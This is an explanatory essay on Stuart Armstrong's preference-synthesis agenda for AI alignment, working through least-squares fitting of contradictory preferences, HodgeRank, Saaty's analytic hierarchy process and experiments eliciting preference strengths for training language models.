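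Armstrong describes the final step as "just an issue of fitting a good regularised approximation to noisy data". The regularisation determines how many of the person's quirks and contradictions remain. He mentions an argument that incoherent preferences do people little harm. For example, a woman who prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Vienna and Vienna to Rome will probably enjoy a holiday in any of them. If the argument is correct, overfitting to the details of such preferences is less harmful than one might fear. Armstrong doesn't claim that it is correct, and thinks this would be very hard to check as part of the synthesis. Even a correct argument would only make it safer to keep the woman's contradictions. It wouldn't help with the rule about the alley, which causes harm in situations it doesn't account for.

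### An order that did not exist before

Armstrong (2020), in *Preference synthesis illustrated*, tried something like this process on himself by ranking ten Star Wars films. He was sure that *The Empire Strikes Back* was very good and *The Phantom Menace* terrible. He compared other films on whatever criteria seemed relevant, such as iconic characters, which favoured *Return of the Jedi* over *The Rise of Skywalker*. He could have placed *Rogue One* in many positions, higher if he emphasised its exciting story and lower if he emphasised emotional arcs. He then compared more pairs to remove circular preferences.

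In the final ranking, most neighbouring films have a single ">" between them, but *Attack of the Clones* and *The Phantom Menace* have five. Armstrong doesn't claim that each sign is one unit, but if it were, this gap would be as wide as the one between *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Revenge of the Sith*, which is seven places lower. He gives no method for choosing the number of signs.

Armstrong writes that this order was not in his head until he constructed it, and that it would have been substantially different in another mood. His audience also influenced it. He really liked *The Rise of Skywalker* but felt he couldn't justify placing it above *A New Hope*, so he ranked them equal. When a reader asked whether the order reflected how much he wanted to watch each film, he replied that this was one of the features he had considered. The ranking therefore combines several criteria.

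Armstrong takes the exercise as evidence for his view that people construct their preference orderings and could construct them differently. One man's ranking of films, which he calls sloppy, is weak evidence about moral priorities, but it shows how much can depend on the choice of criteria. He expects an AI to be more systematic and to produce an order that varies less, but that wouldn't make the order more accurate. A program that always combines the same criteria in the same way will return the same ranking every time, even if the criteria are wrong.

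### Wei Dai's objection: extending a concept

The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that he couldn't see how machine learning could turn some of his own partial preferences into full ones. He values positive conscious experiences, but he doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He considered this a very hard philosophical problem and suggested studying how people reason about such questions in order to teach an AI to do the same.

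Armstrong replied that the problem is one of symbol grounding, which comes before generalisation. He agreed that standard machine learning is "not up to the task yet, at all". His reply clarifies where the agenda's difficulty lies but does not reduce it. Grounding "conscious" through its connotations works in ordinary life because the things that go with consciousness, such as a living body, speech and signs of pain, mostly occur together. A full preference also has to cover systems that have some of these without the others. Armstrong expects a simpler concept, "natural" as a description of products, to break down in unfamiliar environments, and would replace it with "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting". There is no similar list of substitutes for "conscious", because people disagree about which of the things that go with consciousness matter.

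He later worked on the general problem under the name concept extrapolation. The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) describes this as extending a concept sensibly to different situations, such as applying "mass" after learning about special relativity, or "hot dog" to a new combination of sausage and bread. It also discusses when this is possible and whether there is only one way to do it. If there are several, Dai's preference could become several different full preferences, and his existing comparisons might not favour any one of them.

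### Steiner's objection: nothing to check against

Steiner pointed out that the utility function exists in the AI's model of a person, not in the person. Once someone has specified the model and the learning procedure, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its result against. He thought the best it could do was model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he speaks of synthesising the function instead of learning it. But he would say that people lack *consistent* preferences, and that the AI should find a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

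Noise usually means the difference between a measurement and a true value, and here there is no true value, which complicates the idea of fitting noisy data. Armstrong's substitute is the function that an AI with unlimited computing power and a perfect model of the person's brain would calculate from his definition. A practical AI can try to approximate that function, but this doesn't show that the definition is good. When a commenter asked how anyone could be confident that the definition captures what people care about, Armstrong replied that much of the agenda argues for this and that more research is needed.

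Armstrong hopes that the details of the method won't matter much, because even a rough approximation should avoid disasters. His example is an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can easily see that most of them would reject total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI would see it too. The argument is plausible for failures that people would recognise at once. It is less helpful for mistakes such as keeping people healthy when they wanted to keep their own organs, because people themselves may not know which generalisation is right.

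Steiner's post also criticises the agenda for specifying too many parts by hand. He writes that researchers spent years designing features for image recognition before much larger models with far fewer designed parts did better. He suspects that much of the difficulty is hidden in obtaining the partial preferences, because the AI needs both the comparison and the mental model behind it. Armstrong also finds partial preferences tricky to define, and he considers the synthesis fairly doable in practice. If they are right, better regularisation will solve only the easier part of the problem.

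### Is a utility function the right target?

Armstrong knows that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He wants one anyway because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of goals when an agent modifies itself, and easier to transfer between agents or situations. He also expects human preferences to become fixed in the near future, so he would rather construct something stable now than let unstable preferences change until they settle.

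*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the idea that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences at all. It argues, among other things, that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values. For example, an honest person and a person afraid of getting caught may both prefer to return a lost wallet. This objection is stronger against methods that use only choices than against Armstrong's, because a mental model would show what each person is worried about.

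The paper's other main objection is that utility functions neglect values that may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. This applies directly to Armstrong's weighted sum, which will contain an exchange rate between literacy and longer lives even if someone cannot rank one against the other. That rate will have to come from the person's other answers or from the regularisation.

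RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models with human feedback, makes the related point that the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem mostly fail for the data used in such training, because people's preferences drift and depend on context and framing. This is a problem for anyone who claims to find a utility function in the data. Armstrong only claims to build one from the data, so he needs a different defence, and he offers stability.

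Another commenter on the agenda accepted the need for a formal synthesis but doubted that its result should be a utility function. Some goals, such as accepting correction, concern how an AI makes decisions. The designers have to translate these goals into scores for states of the world, and each translation is another chance for error.

A stable utility function also preserves errors, such as the excess weight the AI might give the woman's fear of alleys if it learned that fear in the week after her friend's mugging. Armstrong acknowledges the related problem that many people regard moral growth as part of who they are. He suggests letting a person's values change within certain limits, and thinks the synthesis would have to allow for this from the start.

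## A sorting robot: the proposal worked through in numbers

In the months after he posted his agenda, Armstrong worked out what the synthesis would produce for an imaginary robot with contradictory preferences about sorting objects. *Full toy model for preference learning* calculates the robot's utility function using a formula from *Toy model piece #5*, which Armstrong wrote after his original way of combining preferences gave absurd results.

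### Why adding utilities fails

The original method gives each partial preference its own small utility function and adds these functions up. If someone prefers A to B with a weight of 1, A gains half a point, B loses half a point and everything else gets zero. Armstrong tries this on five preferences, all of weight 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D and B over E. A wins two comparisons and gets 1 point. B wins three and loses one, so it also gets 1 point. C gets −1, and D and E get −0.5 each.

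A and B tie, even though the person preferred A when she compared them directly. If she also preferred B to a sixth option, F, B would overtake A. B scores well partly because more of the questions happened to include it.

Asking the missing questions might not help. The AI could ask her to compare A with D, but she may have no immediate reaction and work out her answer from her preferences for A over B and B over D. Armstrong's rule about simple preferences would exclude that answer.

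The distances are wrong too. The preferences for A over B and B over C put A one point above C. Adding the preference for A over C widens this gap to two points, although that preference already followed from the other two. If anything, a weight of only 1 for A over C is a reason to keep the gap small.

### Fitting the gaps instead

Armstrong's repair treats each weight as a statement about distance. A preference for A over B with weight w means that A should score w more than B. The stated gaps may contradict each other, so he chooses the utilities that minimise the total of

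w · (w − (U(better) − U(worse)))²

over all the preferences. He calls this total the energy. If a partial preference compares several pairs of outcomes, he averages the squared mismatches over those pairs, so that it doesn't count for more just because it covers more of them.

In the example every weight is 1, and we can set B to zero. D appears in only one comparison, so D = −1 matches it exactly, and so does E = −1. For A and C, three terms remain:

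(1 − A)² + (1 + C)² + (1 − (A − C))²

At the minimum, 2A − C = 2 and A − 2C = 2, which gives A = 2/3 and C = −2/3. A is now above B, as the person said. The gap between A and C is 4/3, which is between the 1 she stated and the 2 that her other answers add up to. Adding the comparison B over F would put F at −1 and would not change the other scores.

### The robot's preferences

The robot works in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt. Red cubes and blue eggs, which Armstrong calls rubes and bleggs, appear on the belt, which carries them one square to the right at every time step and eventually out of the room. The robot can walk around, pick up an object and put it down. Armstrong imagines that someone trained it sloppily, leaving it with many overlapping preferences about where objects should go. He wanted to use a real machine learning agent, but he couldn't find one with contradictory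 preferences that was also easy to interpret.

The weights below reproduce Armstrong's result. The robot cares a little less about eggs, so each of their weights is 3 lower.

| Preference | Cube | Egg |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |

The cube's weights don't fit together, because the two steps by way of the floor add up to 24, while the direct comparison gives 20. Let the floor be zero. The two floor comparisons have the same weight, so the right bin gets some score u and the wrong bin gets −u. The formula then minimises

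20 · (20 − 2u)² + 2 · 12 · (12 − u)²

and the solution is u = (20² + 12²) / (2·20 + 12) = 10.46. This lies between the 10 that the direct comparison implies and the 12 that the floor comparisons imply. The same calculation for eggs gives 8.60.

Any positive scores would make the robot sort correctly when it has time for everything, but the exact numbers matter when it doesn't. If it can sort either five cubes or six eggs before they leave the room, it would choose the cubes under the fitted scores, by 52.3 to 51.6. With scores from the direct comparisons alone, 10 per cube and 8.5 per egg, it would choose the eggs, by 51 to 50.

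### One weight with two jobs

In Armstrong's formula the weight appears twice, as the size of the gap and as the importance of matching it. If all three cube comparisons were equally important, the answer would be 10.67 instead of 10.46. Armstrong accepts that size and importance could be separate in some agents, but thinks they generally go together in humans. Someone with a very weak preference for one option thinks it is hardly better and also doesn't much mind which one she gets.

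But people can be certain about small differences. Suppose a woman is comparing three flats. The first two are identical except that the second costs ten euros a month more, and the third is clearly worse. She puts the first above the second by 1, and she is surer of this than of her other two comparisons. She puts both of them above the third by 10, since ten euros is too little to affect her answer. If all three comparisons have equal weight, the fitted gap between the first two flats is 0.67. Under Armstrong's formula it is 0.17, because the smallest stated gap gets the least weight and is therefore changed the most to make the three comparisons consistent.

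The weight's double role also inflates the fitted gap when answers are noisy. If someone gives a weight of 10 to one phrasing of a question and 30 to another, the average is 20. Fitting the two answers separately gives a gap of (10² + 30²) / (10 + 30) = 25, because the larger answer counts for more in the fit. Armstrong avoids this by having the machine learning group the different phrasings and average their weights before the fit. The result then depends on whether the algorithm identifies two phrasings as the same question.

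He also gives the robot very slight preferences between floor squares and assumes that the algorithm will dismiss them as irrelevant. He writes that a real machine learning agent would improve this part of the example more than any other. The formula contains no regularisation, so it fits whatever weights it receives. Only the grouping step that he assumes can protect against overfitting.

### Eggs on the conveyor belt

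The robot dislikes moving any object to the right along the belt. It also weakly prefers a cube on the floor to a cube on the belt. The corresponding preference for eggs should be weaker by 3, which would make it negative, so Armstrong sets it to zero. As a result, no preference connects eggs on the belt with eggs anywhere else.

Armstrong calls two outcomes linked if a chain of comparisons leads from one to the other. The formula determines differences in utility only within a group of linked outcomes, so Armstrong gives all groups the same average. If a person had stated only that they prefer A to C and B to D, each with weight 1, then A and B would get 0.5, C and D would get −0.5, and E would get 0.

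For the eggs, this rule produces an artefact. Suppose each step to the right lowers an egg's score by 1 and the belt's four positions average zero. The positions then score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so an egg at the left end of the belt is worth more than an egg on the floor. The robot would gain by moving an egg from the floor to the belt, even though nobody wants it to. Armstrong notes that these values are odd and that an egg on the belt should never score above zero. He adds that they seldom matter, because the robot can usually lift an object off before it leaves the room.

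When a commenter asked why all groups should have the same average, Armstrong replied that there is no information to distinguish them. That is true, but equal averages are still an assumption about value. If someone has compared hotels only with hotels and prisons only with prisons, the rule makes the average hotel as good as the average prison, and the best prison better than the worst hotel. Without information comparing the groups, the gap between them could fall anywhere in a wide range, and a single utility function can't express that uncertainty.

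An AI can easily detect unlinked groups and connect any two of them by asking one more question. But if the person overstates the gap in that one comparison by 5, every score in one group will be off by 5 relative to the other, and no other comparison will reveal the error.

### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong gives the robot two opinions about its own preferences. One is that only preferences involving bins should matter. This opinion has a small weight, but it acts on the weights of the other preferences, and the belt preferences are weak enough that it reduces their weights to zero. Doing so removes the strange scores for eggs. It would also remove a sensible preference that was weak and unrelated to bins.

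The robot's other opinion is that it should treat cubes and eggs alike. At a strength of 1, this opinion would move the two sets of weights towards each other, from 20 and 17 to 19 and 18 in the direct comparisons and from 12 and 9 to 11 and 10 in the floor comparisons. The fitted scores would become 9.84 for a cube and 9.22 for an egg, so the robot would sort six eggs instead of five cubes. At a strength of 1.5 or more, cubes and eggs would both score 9.53.

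Armstrong also considers a preference about the synthesis itself. The robot's weights can change when someone rephrases a question, and each weight's standard deviation measures how much it varies. He suggests reducing every weight by its standard deviation before the fit. The final function combines the reduced and unreduced versions, in shares that depend partly on how much default weight the designer gives the standard method.

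Like regularisation, this penalty makes uncertain numbers smaller. But a penalty on squared scores loses influence as answers accumulate, whereas the variation between phrasings stays about the same however many the AI tries. If the AI has asked a question only once, there is no variation to subtract, so the preference it has the least data on isn't penalised.

The weight's double role also causes trouble here. Suppose the cube's two floor comparisons have a standard deviation of 4 and the direct comparison has a standard deviation of zero. The weights become 20, 8 and 8, and the cube's score falls to 9.67, below both the 10 and the 12 that the original answers implied. Uncertainty about the floor comparisons is a good reason to rely on them less, but it isn't evidence that the gaps are smaller. Reducing only the importance of the floor comparisons would give a score of 10.33.

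The penalty also can't correct mistakes the robot makes every time. One commenter asked what the method would do about people who can't use a scale consistently across several orders of magnitude and don't know it. Such a person may give steady answers that are wrong by a factor of ten. The commenter wanted the AI to learn about these errors from data other than survey answers.

Armstrong's last complication is a second robot doing the same job. Asked beforehand, the first robot values an object the same whichever robot sorts it. Halfway through the task, it mainly wants its own total to catch up with the other robot's. Armstrong represents this later preference with a smoothed version of the smaller of the two totals, so the value of one more cube depends on which robot is ahead. The designer has to choose between the earlier and later answers, unless the robot has an opinion about which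 should count.

### Purple objects

After a while, purple cubes and purple eggs appear on the belt. Armstrong describes three ways to extend the robot's utility function to them:

- The robot ignores purple objects. This requires a sharp boundary somewhere between a slightly purple red cube and a slightly red purple cube.
- The robot treats a purple cube as partly a red cube and scales the reward accordingly.
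- The robot puts purple cubes and purple eggs in the two middle bins, so that the four bins form a scale from cube to egg.

All three functions agree on every red cube and blue egg, so no held-out comparison between familiar objects can distinguish them. Armstrong writes that the choice among them will depend on how the machine learning extrapolates concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on the robot's preferences about its preferences.

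The second option has the side effect of favoring the cube bin. If an object counts as half cube and half egg, the cube bin is worth half of 10.46 minus half of 8.60, or 0.93, and the egg bin is worth −0.93. The robot will therefore put the object in the cube bin, because its utility function gives cubes more weight. The same goes for any object that counts as more than about 45% cube.

Armstrong then introduces a purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty flat faces. Its colour is exactly halfway between red and blue, and its shape is nearly round but has sharp edges. In his robot's web of connotations, sharp edges are the strongest feature after colour, so the icosahedron counts as closer to a cube. Another robot with the same preferences about cubes and eggs could classify it as closer to an egg.

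Finally, completely unfamiliar objects arrive. Some are alive, some float, and some change shape as they move. The robot can press a button to stop them coming. If its utility function ignores unfamiliar objects, pressing the button has no value. If the function still includes the penalties for objects that leave on the belt, a cautious robot might press the button, because any of these objects could count as a cube.

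### What the leftover error measures

The robot's scores are calculated with a form of least-squares ranking on a graph. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed this kind of ranking, now known as HodgeRank, for data such as film ratings. Each option is a point, and a line labelled with the stated gap joins any two options that someone has compared. The method finds the scores whose differences match these gaps with the least total squared error, giving more importance to pairs with more comparisons. Unlike Armstrong, Jiang and colleagues keep a pair's importance separate from the size of its gap.

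Their work also explains why simple addition failed. HodgeRank generalises the Borda count, a voting method that adds up points, to data with missing comparisons. If the person had compared each pair of Armstrong's five options once, adding and fitting would have given the same scores apart from the unit. But she compared B with four other options and A with only two, and addition doesn't correct for that difference.

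After the fit, some error usually remains. Jiang and colleagues call this error a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, because it measures how far the answers are from fitting any single set of scores. The table shows the error for three equally important options. A negative number in the third column means the person prefers C to A, which makes her preferences circular.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Fitted scores for A, B, C | Leftover squared error | Share of total |
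|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67, 0, −0.67 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.67, −0.67, 0 | 8.33 | 76% |

The first two gaps should add up to the third. If they don't, the leftover error is one third of the squared difference. The difference is 1 in the second row and 3 in the third row, where the preferences form a cycle of equal strength.

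If the stated gaps in the circle were 100, 100 and −100, the fitted scores would still be 0, 0 and 0. **Someone who is indifferent among the options would get the same scores as someone with strong preferences that run in a circle.** The leftover error would be zero for the indifferent person and 30,000 for the other, so an AI that keeps only the scores can't distinguish the two.

In the last row the fit reverses two of the person's three answers. She preferred B to C and C to A, but the scores put C above B and A above C. The order A, B, C would have reversed only one. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* considers both kinds of repair, least squares and changing as few comparisons as possible. When the three preferences form a circle and are equally strong, making the fewest changes means reversing any one of them, and nothing in the data favours one over another.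 Least squares avoids this arbitrary choice by giving all three options the same score. It is also much easier to compute for long lists. Neither repair shows which of her answers was a mistake, or whether any was.

Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles don't necessarily come from noise. One person can produce them by judging on several criteria, as the car buyer did when she considered speed, then safety, then looks. The AI would learn more by showing her the cycle and asking which criterion matters most than by setting the three scores equal.

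A large leftover error doesn't always mean there are cycles. Austin (2012), in *Who's Number 1?*, ranked 120 college football teams from their 683 games in the 2010 season, counting every win as a gap of 1. His figures imply that about 52% of the sum of the squared results was left over. Yet of the 965 groups of three teams that had all played each other, only 122 had results that formed a cycle. Much of the error not caused by cycles comes from the scoring. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A should beat C by 2, but a win can only be recorded as 1. Armstrong's five preferences have the same flaw, since A, B and C conflict only because all the weights are 1.

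A small leftover error can be just as misleading. Five options have four gaps to estimate, so four comparisons that link them all without forming a loop will always fit perfectly, even if the person answered at random. Armstrong's example has five comparisons and therefore only one loop. The scores of D and E match her answers exactly because no other comparison could conflict with those answers. To make the error informative, the AI has to ask questions whose answers it could predict from earlier ones.

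The method also shows where the inconsistencies are. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The cycles then involve only similar foods, so the ranking is reliable between the groups and unreliable within them. If the cycles run through long chains of options, even the broad order is doubtful. *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020) applies a similar idea to options that vary continuously, such as the weight and sportiness of a car.

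Some recent models keep the circular part. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a component for cycles to the usual difference between scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes a similar split for aligning language models. One of its constructions places the options evenly around a circle and scores each pair by the sine of the angle between them. With three options, each beats the next by 0.87. These models can predict circular choices that Bradley–Terry can't, but an AI that needs one number per outcome can't use the circular part.

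### A network trained on circular preferences

Armstrong only assumes the machine learning step, but Jan Hendrik Kirchner ran a small fit in 2022. He used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a neural network to score the items on a list, based on an artificial chooser's choices between pairs of them. After 20,000 training steps, the network fitted the comparisons almost perfectly. Its scores put the items in the right order, with roughly equal gaps between consecutive items.

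The chooser always picked the higher item, so the size of those equal steps must come from the network and how long it was trained, not from the chooser's preferences.

Kirchner then made about 10% of the choices random, and the network still recovered the right order. When he made some of the preferences circular, it still approximated the order reasonably well, but the scores of the items in and around the loop moved close together. Kirchner found this promising. If people confuse options of similar value, their inconsistent answers might be used to estimate how far apart the options are in value, which would otherwise require questions about lotteries.

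This would work for loops that come from confusion, but not for the car buyer's loop. She may see large differences between the cars, yet the network would give all three similar scores. The network produces only scores, so a user would have to look at its errors on individual comparisons to notice the conflict.

Commenters asked why Kirchner had used a neural network when a table with one score per item or a chess-style rating system would do. He agreed that the network was overkill for his example, but said it can score a new item by its similarity to familiar ones, whereas a rating system gives every new item the same starting score. His experiments with sorted, noisy and circular lists don't test this ability. Armstrong's synthesis depends on it, because a network trained only on red cubes and blue eggs will also produce a score for a purple cube, and that score will depend on how the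 network happens to represent colour and shape.

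## Asking people how much better one option is

Armstrong's robot came with exact weights, but a real person has to say how much better one option is than another. In *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, Nuño Sempere (2021) presented a small web application called the utility function extractor, which shows the user two items and asks how many times as valuable the first is as the second. For example, a user might answer that Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory is worth about 50 times as much as the popular psychology book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. This means she values one such paper about as much as 50 such books.

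An answer like "ten times as valuable" needs a zero point, which utility functions normally lack. Here, zero is the value of a document that makes no difference. But research can also do harm, and such a ratio makes no sense between a useful paper and a harmful one. Sempere's first version therefore assumed that all research has positive value.

The application chooses its questions by merge sort, a method that sorts short lists and then merges them. Fifteen items form 105 pairs, but merge sort needs at most 45 comparisons to put them in order. Users never compare two items whose order already follows from their earlier answers, so they can't state a circular preference. Sempere counts this as a strength, though it also means the results can't show whether anyone's preferences were circular.

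The ratios can still conflict. In one of Sempere's examples, a second document is worth about 50 times the first and a third is worth 100 times the second. The third should then be worth 5,000 times the first, but the direct answer was about 1,000.

### Six researchers, fifteen documents

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) tried the application on six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The researchers each spent one or two hours comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Shannon's paper.

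The six ranked the documents fairly similarly, but they disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one was than another. For Fin Moorhouse, the most valuable document was worth about 126,000 times the least valuable, and for Gavin Leech, about four trillion times. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 40 million.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers about neighbouring documents implied that one document was worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, yet one of his ratios was 10 by one set of comparisons and 50,000 by another. Sempere gives these as examples and doesn't count how often the answers were inconsistent.

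Some of this inconsistency probably comes from uncertainty about facts rather than values. Sempere asked what difference each document had made to the world, and one participant, Linch Zhang, commented that he had very little intuition about this. He thinks most of the impact of research depends on whether a few specific things happened, such as a funder making a better decision because of a report. Another commenter, Gavin (presumably Leech), defended a ratio of 11 orders of magnitude between the book *Superintelligence* and a short wiki entry. He reasoned that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times as important and contained 1,000 times as many new points. If he overstated each factor tenfold, his ratio is a thousand times too large, even if he knows exactly what he cares about.

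Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, then asked six researchers to value nine grants by the funder Open Philanthropy, this time with ranges that should contain the right answer with 90% probability. Most of them used two methods. One was the extractor. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and the reference grants with a year of one well-known researcher's work. In many cases, a person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. Some participants preferred a third method, dividing about 100 points among the grants, because it was less painful than comparing pairs.

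After an hour's discussion, most of the participants' ranges overlapped. Sempere calls this a weak sign of accuracy, since people may converge by sharing what they know or by giving in to social pressure. For important decisions he now recommends estimating each step by which a grant might do good. He tried this on a research centre and got a 0.081% reduction in the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The steps he lists multiply to 0.162%. He apparently halved this by also multiplying by the initial 50% chance of a good outcome, which the improvement from 50% to 55% already takes into account. An outsider can find this mistake because the calculation is written out, but couldn't check a statement that one grant is worth 30 times another in the same way.

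### Turning ratios into scores

To get scores from conflicting ratios, Sempere's 2022 exercise gives one reference document a value of 1. For each other document, it uses every chain of comparisons that leads steadily up or steadily down to the reference. The document's score is the geometric mean of the values these chains imply. If three chains imply that a document is worth 60, 20 and 25 times the reference, its score is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

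The result depends on which item is the reference. Suppose someone says that A is worth 2 times B, B is worth 10 times C, and A is worth 100 times C. With C as the reference, B gets 10, and A gets the geometric mean of 20 (2 × 10) and 100, which is about 45. This makes A worth about 4.5 times B. With B as the reference, A is worth 2 times B and 20 times C, and the direct comparison of A with C has no effect. A later version of the application uses each item as the reference in turn and averages the results.

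In the comments on Sempere's post, Ryan Carey suggested placing all the documents on a logarithmic scale and minimising the squared errors in the gaps between them. This is the least-squares method from the sorting robot, applied to logarithms because they turn multiplication into addition. The table shows the result for A, B and C.

| Comparison | Stated ratio | Its logarithm (base 10) | Fitted logarithm | Fitted ratio |
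|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 3.4 |
| B to C | 10 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 17.1 |
| A to C | 100 | 2.00 | 1.77 | 58.5 |

The stated 100 is five times the 20 that the other two answers imply. Least squares spreads this discrepancy equally over the three ratios, changing each by a factor of the cube root of 5, or 1.71. No item has to serve as the reference. If someone has compared every pair, *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (2022) gives a shortcut, which is to put all the ratios in a square table and take the geometric mean of each row. A's row contains 1, 2 and 100, B's contains 1/2, 1 and 10, and C's contains 1/100, 1/10 and 1. The means are 5.85, 1.71 and 0.10, and their ratios match those in the last column above.

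Decision analysts have used ratio questions since the 1970s, when Thomas L. Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process. People compare criteria two at a time on a scale where 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more important and 9 extremely more important. They then compare the options on each criterion in the same way. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987) describes using the method to help a teenage son choose a college. He judged ambience twice as important as reputation, 3 times as important as academics and 7 times as important as location. Ambience received nearly half the total weight, and Northwestern beat Swarthmore by 0.387 to 0.270.

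The usual way to calculate these weights is Saaty's eigenvector method. It looks for weights w and a number λ such that, for every option i,

a(i,1)·w(1) + a(i,2)·w(2) + … + a(i,n)·w(n) = λ·w(i)

where a(i,j) is the stated ratio of option i to option j. If the ratios are perfectly consistent, every term on the left equals w(i), so λ equals n, the number of options. If they conflict, the largest λ that solves the equations is greater than n. Saaty's inconsistency index is (λ − n) / (n − 1). The consistency ratio divides this index by its average for tables filled with random answers, and *A clustering approach for pairwise comparison matrices* (2024) reports Saaty's rule that the ratio should stay below 0.1.

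With three options, the eigenvector method gives the same weights as the geometric means. For A, B and C, λ is 3.29 and the index is 0.147. Random answers on Saaty's scale have an average index of about 0.52. Dividing 0.147 by 0.52 gives a consistency ratio of 0.28, so the person should reconsider her answers. With more options the two methods can differ, but for the son's four criteria the weights differ by at most about half a percentage point. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026) notes that the eigenvector method remains more popular although the geometric mean has strong axiomatic support. One argument for the geometric mean is that it gives equivalent weights whether the table records how many times better or how many times worse each option is, while the eigenvector method may not if the answers are inconsistent.

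A table can pass the test despite a large conflict. When the son compared the colleges by location, he rated Vanderbilt 3 times as good as Swarthmore and 4 times as good as Carnegie Mellon. Swarthmore should then be about 1.3 times as good as Carnegie Mellon, but he rated it 7 times as good. The consistency ratio for the whole table was 0.092, just below the limit. A table can also fail when the person isn't confused. If A is 9 times as good as B and B is 9 times as good as C, A should be 81 times as good as C, but the scale stops at 9. Answering 9 all three times gives a consistency ratio of 0.53.

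### What choices between answers leave out

Giving a number takes more effort than making a plain choice, so numbers are worth asking for only if they add something useful. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers of language models need them, because training that improves a model's responses to some prompts (users' questions or instructions) makes its responses to others worse. They followed 100 test comparisons through an ordinary training run. The average fit improved, but for 27% of the comparisons it was worse at the end than at the start.

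Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better poem. Anna cares more about the medical answer, so she prefers model 1, while Ben cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. If we show each of them the two medical answers and then the two poems, they make identical choices. Any algorithm that works only from these choices will pick the same model for both, so it will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more choices of this kind won't help, because Anna and Ben also agree about the better response to every other prompt.

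The same problem arises with only one person. Her choices fit both Anna's priorities and Ben's, so they don't determine which model she would prefer.

However, the proof only covers choices between answers to the same prompt. If we asked Anna and Ben to choose between the two models, or between the better medical answer and the better poem, one plain choice would distinguish them. Choices within a single prompt don't show how improvements on different prompts compare. People can provide that information by stating amounts or by choosing between lotteries, as the traveller did with Cardiff and Amsterdam. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying lottery choices in future work.

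They also argue that choice frequencies don't already contain this information. Bradley–Terry assigns about the same importance to correcting an obvious spelling mistake as to correcting dangerous medical advice, just as it did with the extra euro and the right hand. Most training datasets also contain only one choice per pair of answers, so there is no frequency to measure.

### Putting a price on better answers

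Whitfill and Slocum instead ask for willingness to pay, the most a person would spend to get the better answer rather than the worse one. Five people they hired gave more than 25,000 such judgements on pairs of chatbot responses, though nobody actually paid. The labelers reported that stating an amount took about 6 to 10% longer than just choosing. One high amount was 6.34, for a proper explanation of data structures over a response that was only a spreadsheet error message. A slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" got a low amount, 0.13.

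The training method treats each amount w as the gap between the scores of the two responses and minimises

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

summed over all the pairs. The score r measures how much more probable a response has become since the start of training, multiplied by a constant β. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, so it acts as regularisation. The comparison method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same kind of score but learns only from which response won.

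In the first experiment, labelers gave choices and amounts for three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on amounts correctly identified the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so plain choices were usually enough. In those 48, amounts were right 92% of the time and choices 33%, which adds up to more than 100% because a tie counts as correct for both. The percentages imply 12 ties, with amounts right in 32 of the other 36 cases.

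This is good evidence that the amounts carry information that the choices lack, but the test favors the amounts. The same people stated their amounts just before giving their overall preference, so some may have simply added the amounts up. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

In a second experiment, an existing reward model replaced human judgements with the exact gaps between options. Training on these gaps produced 50% more reward than training on choices, which measures the benefit of knowing preference strengths without error. The third experiment used people's judgements of how much better one option was to train a language model with seven billion parameters.

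| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the right response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by the AI model Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

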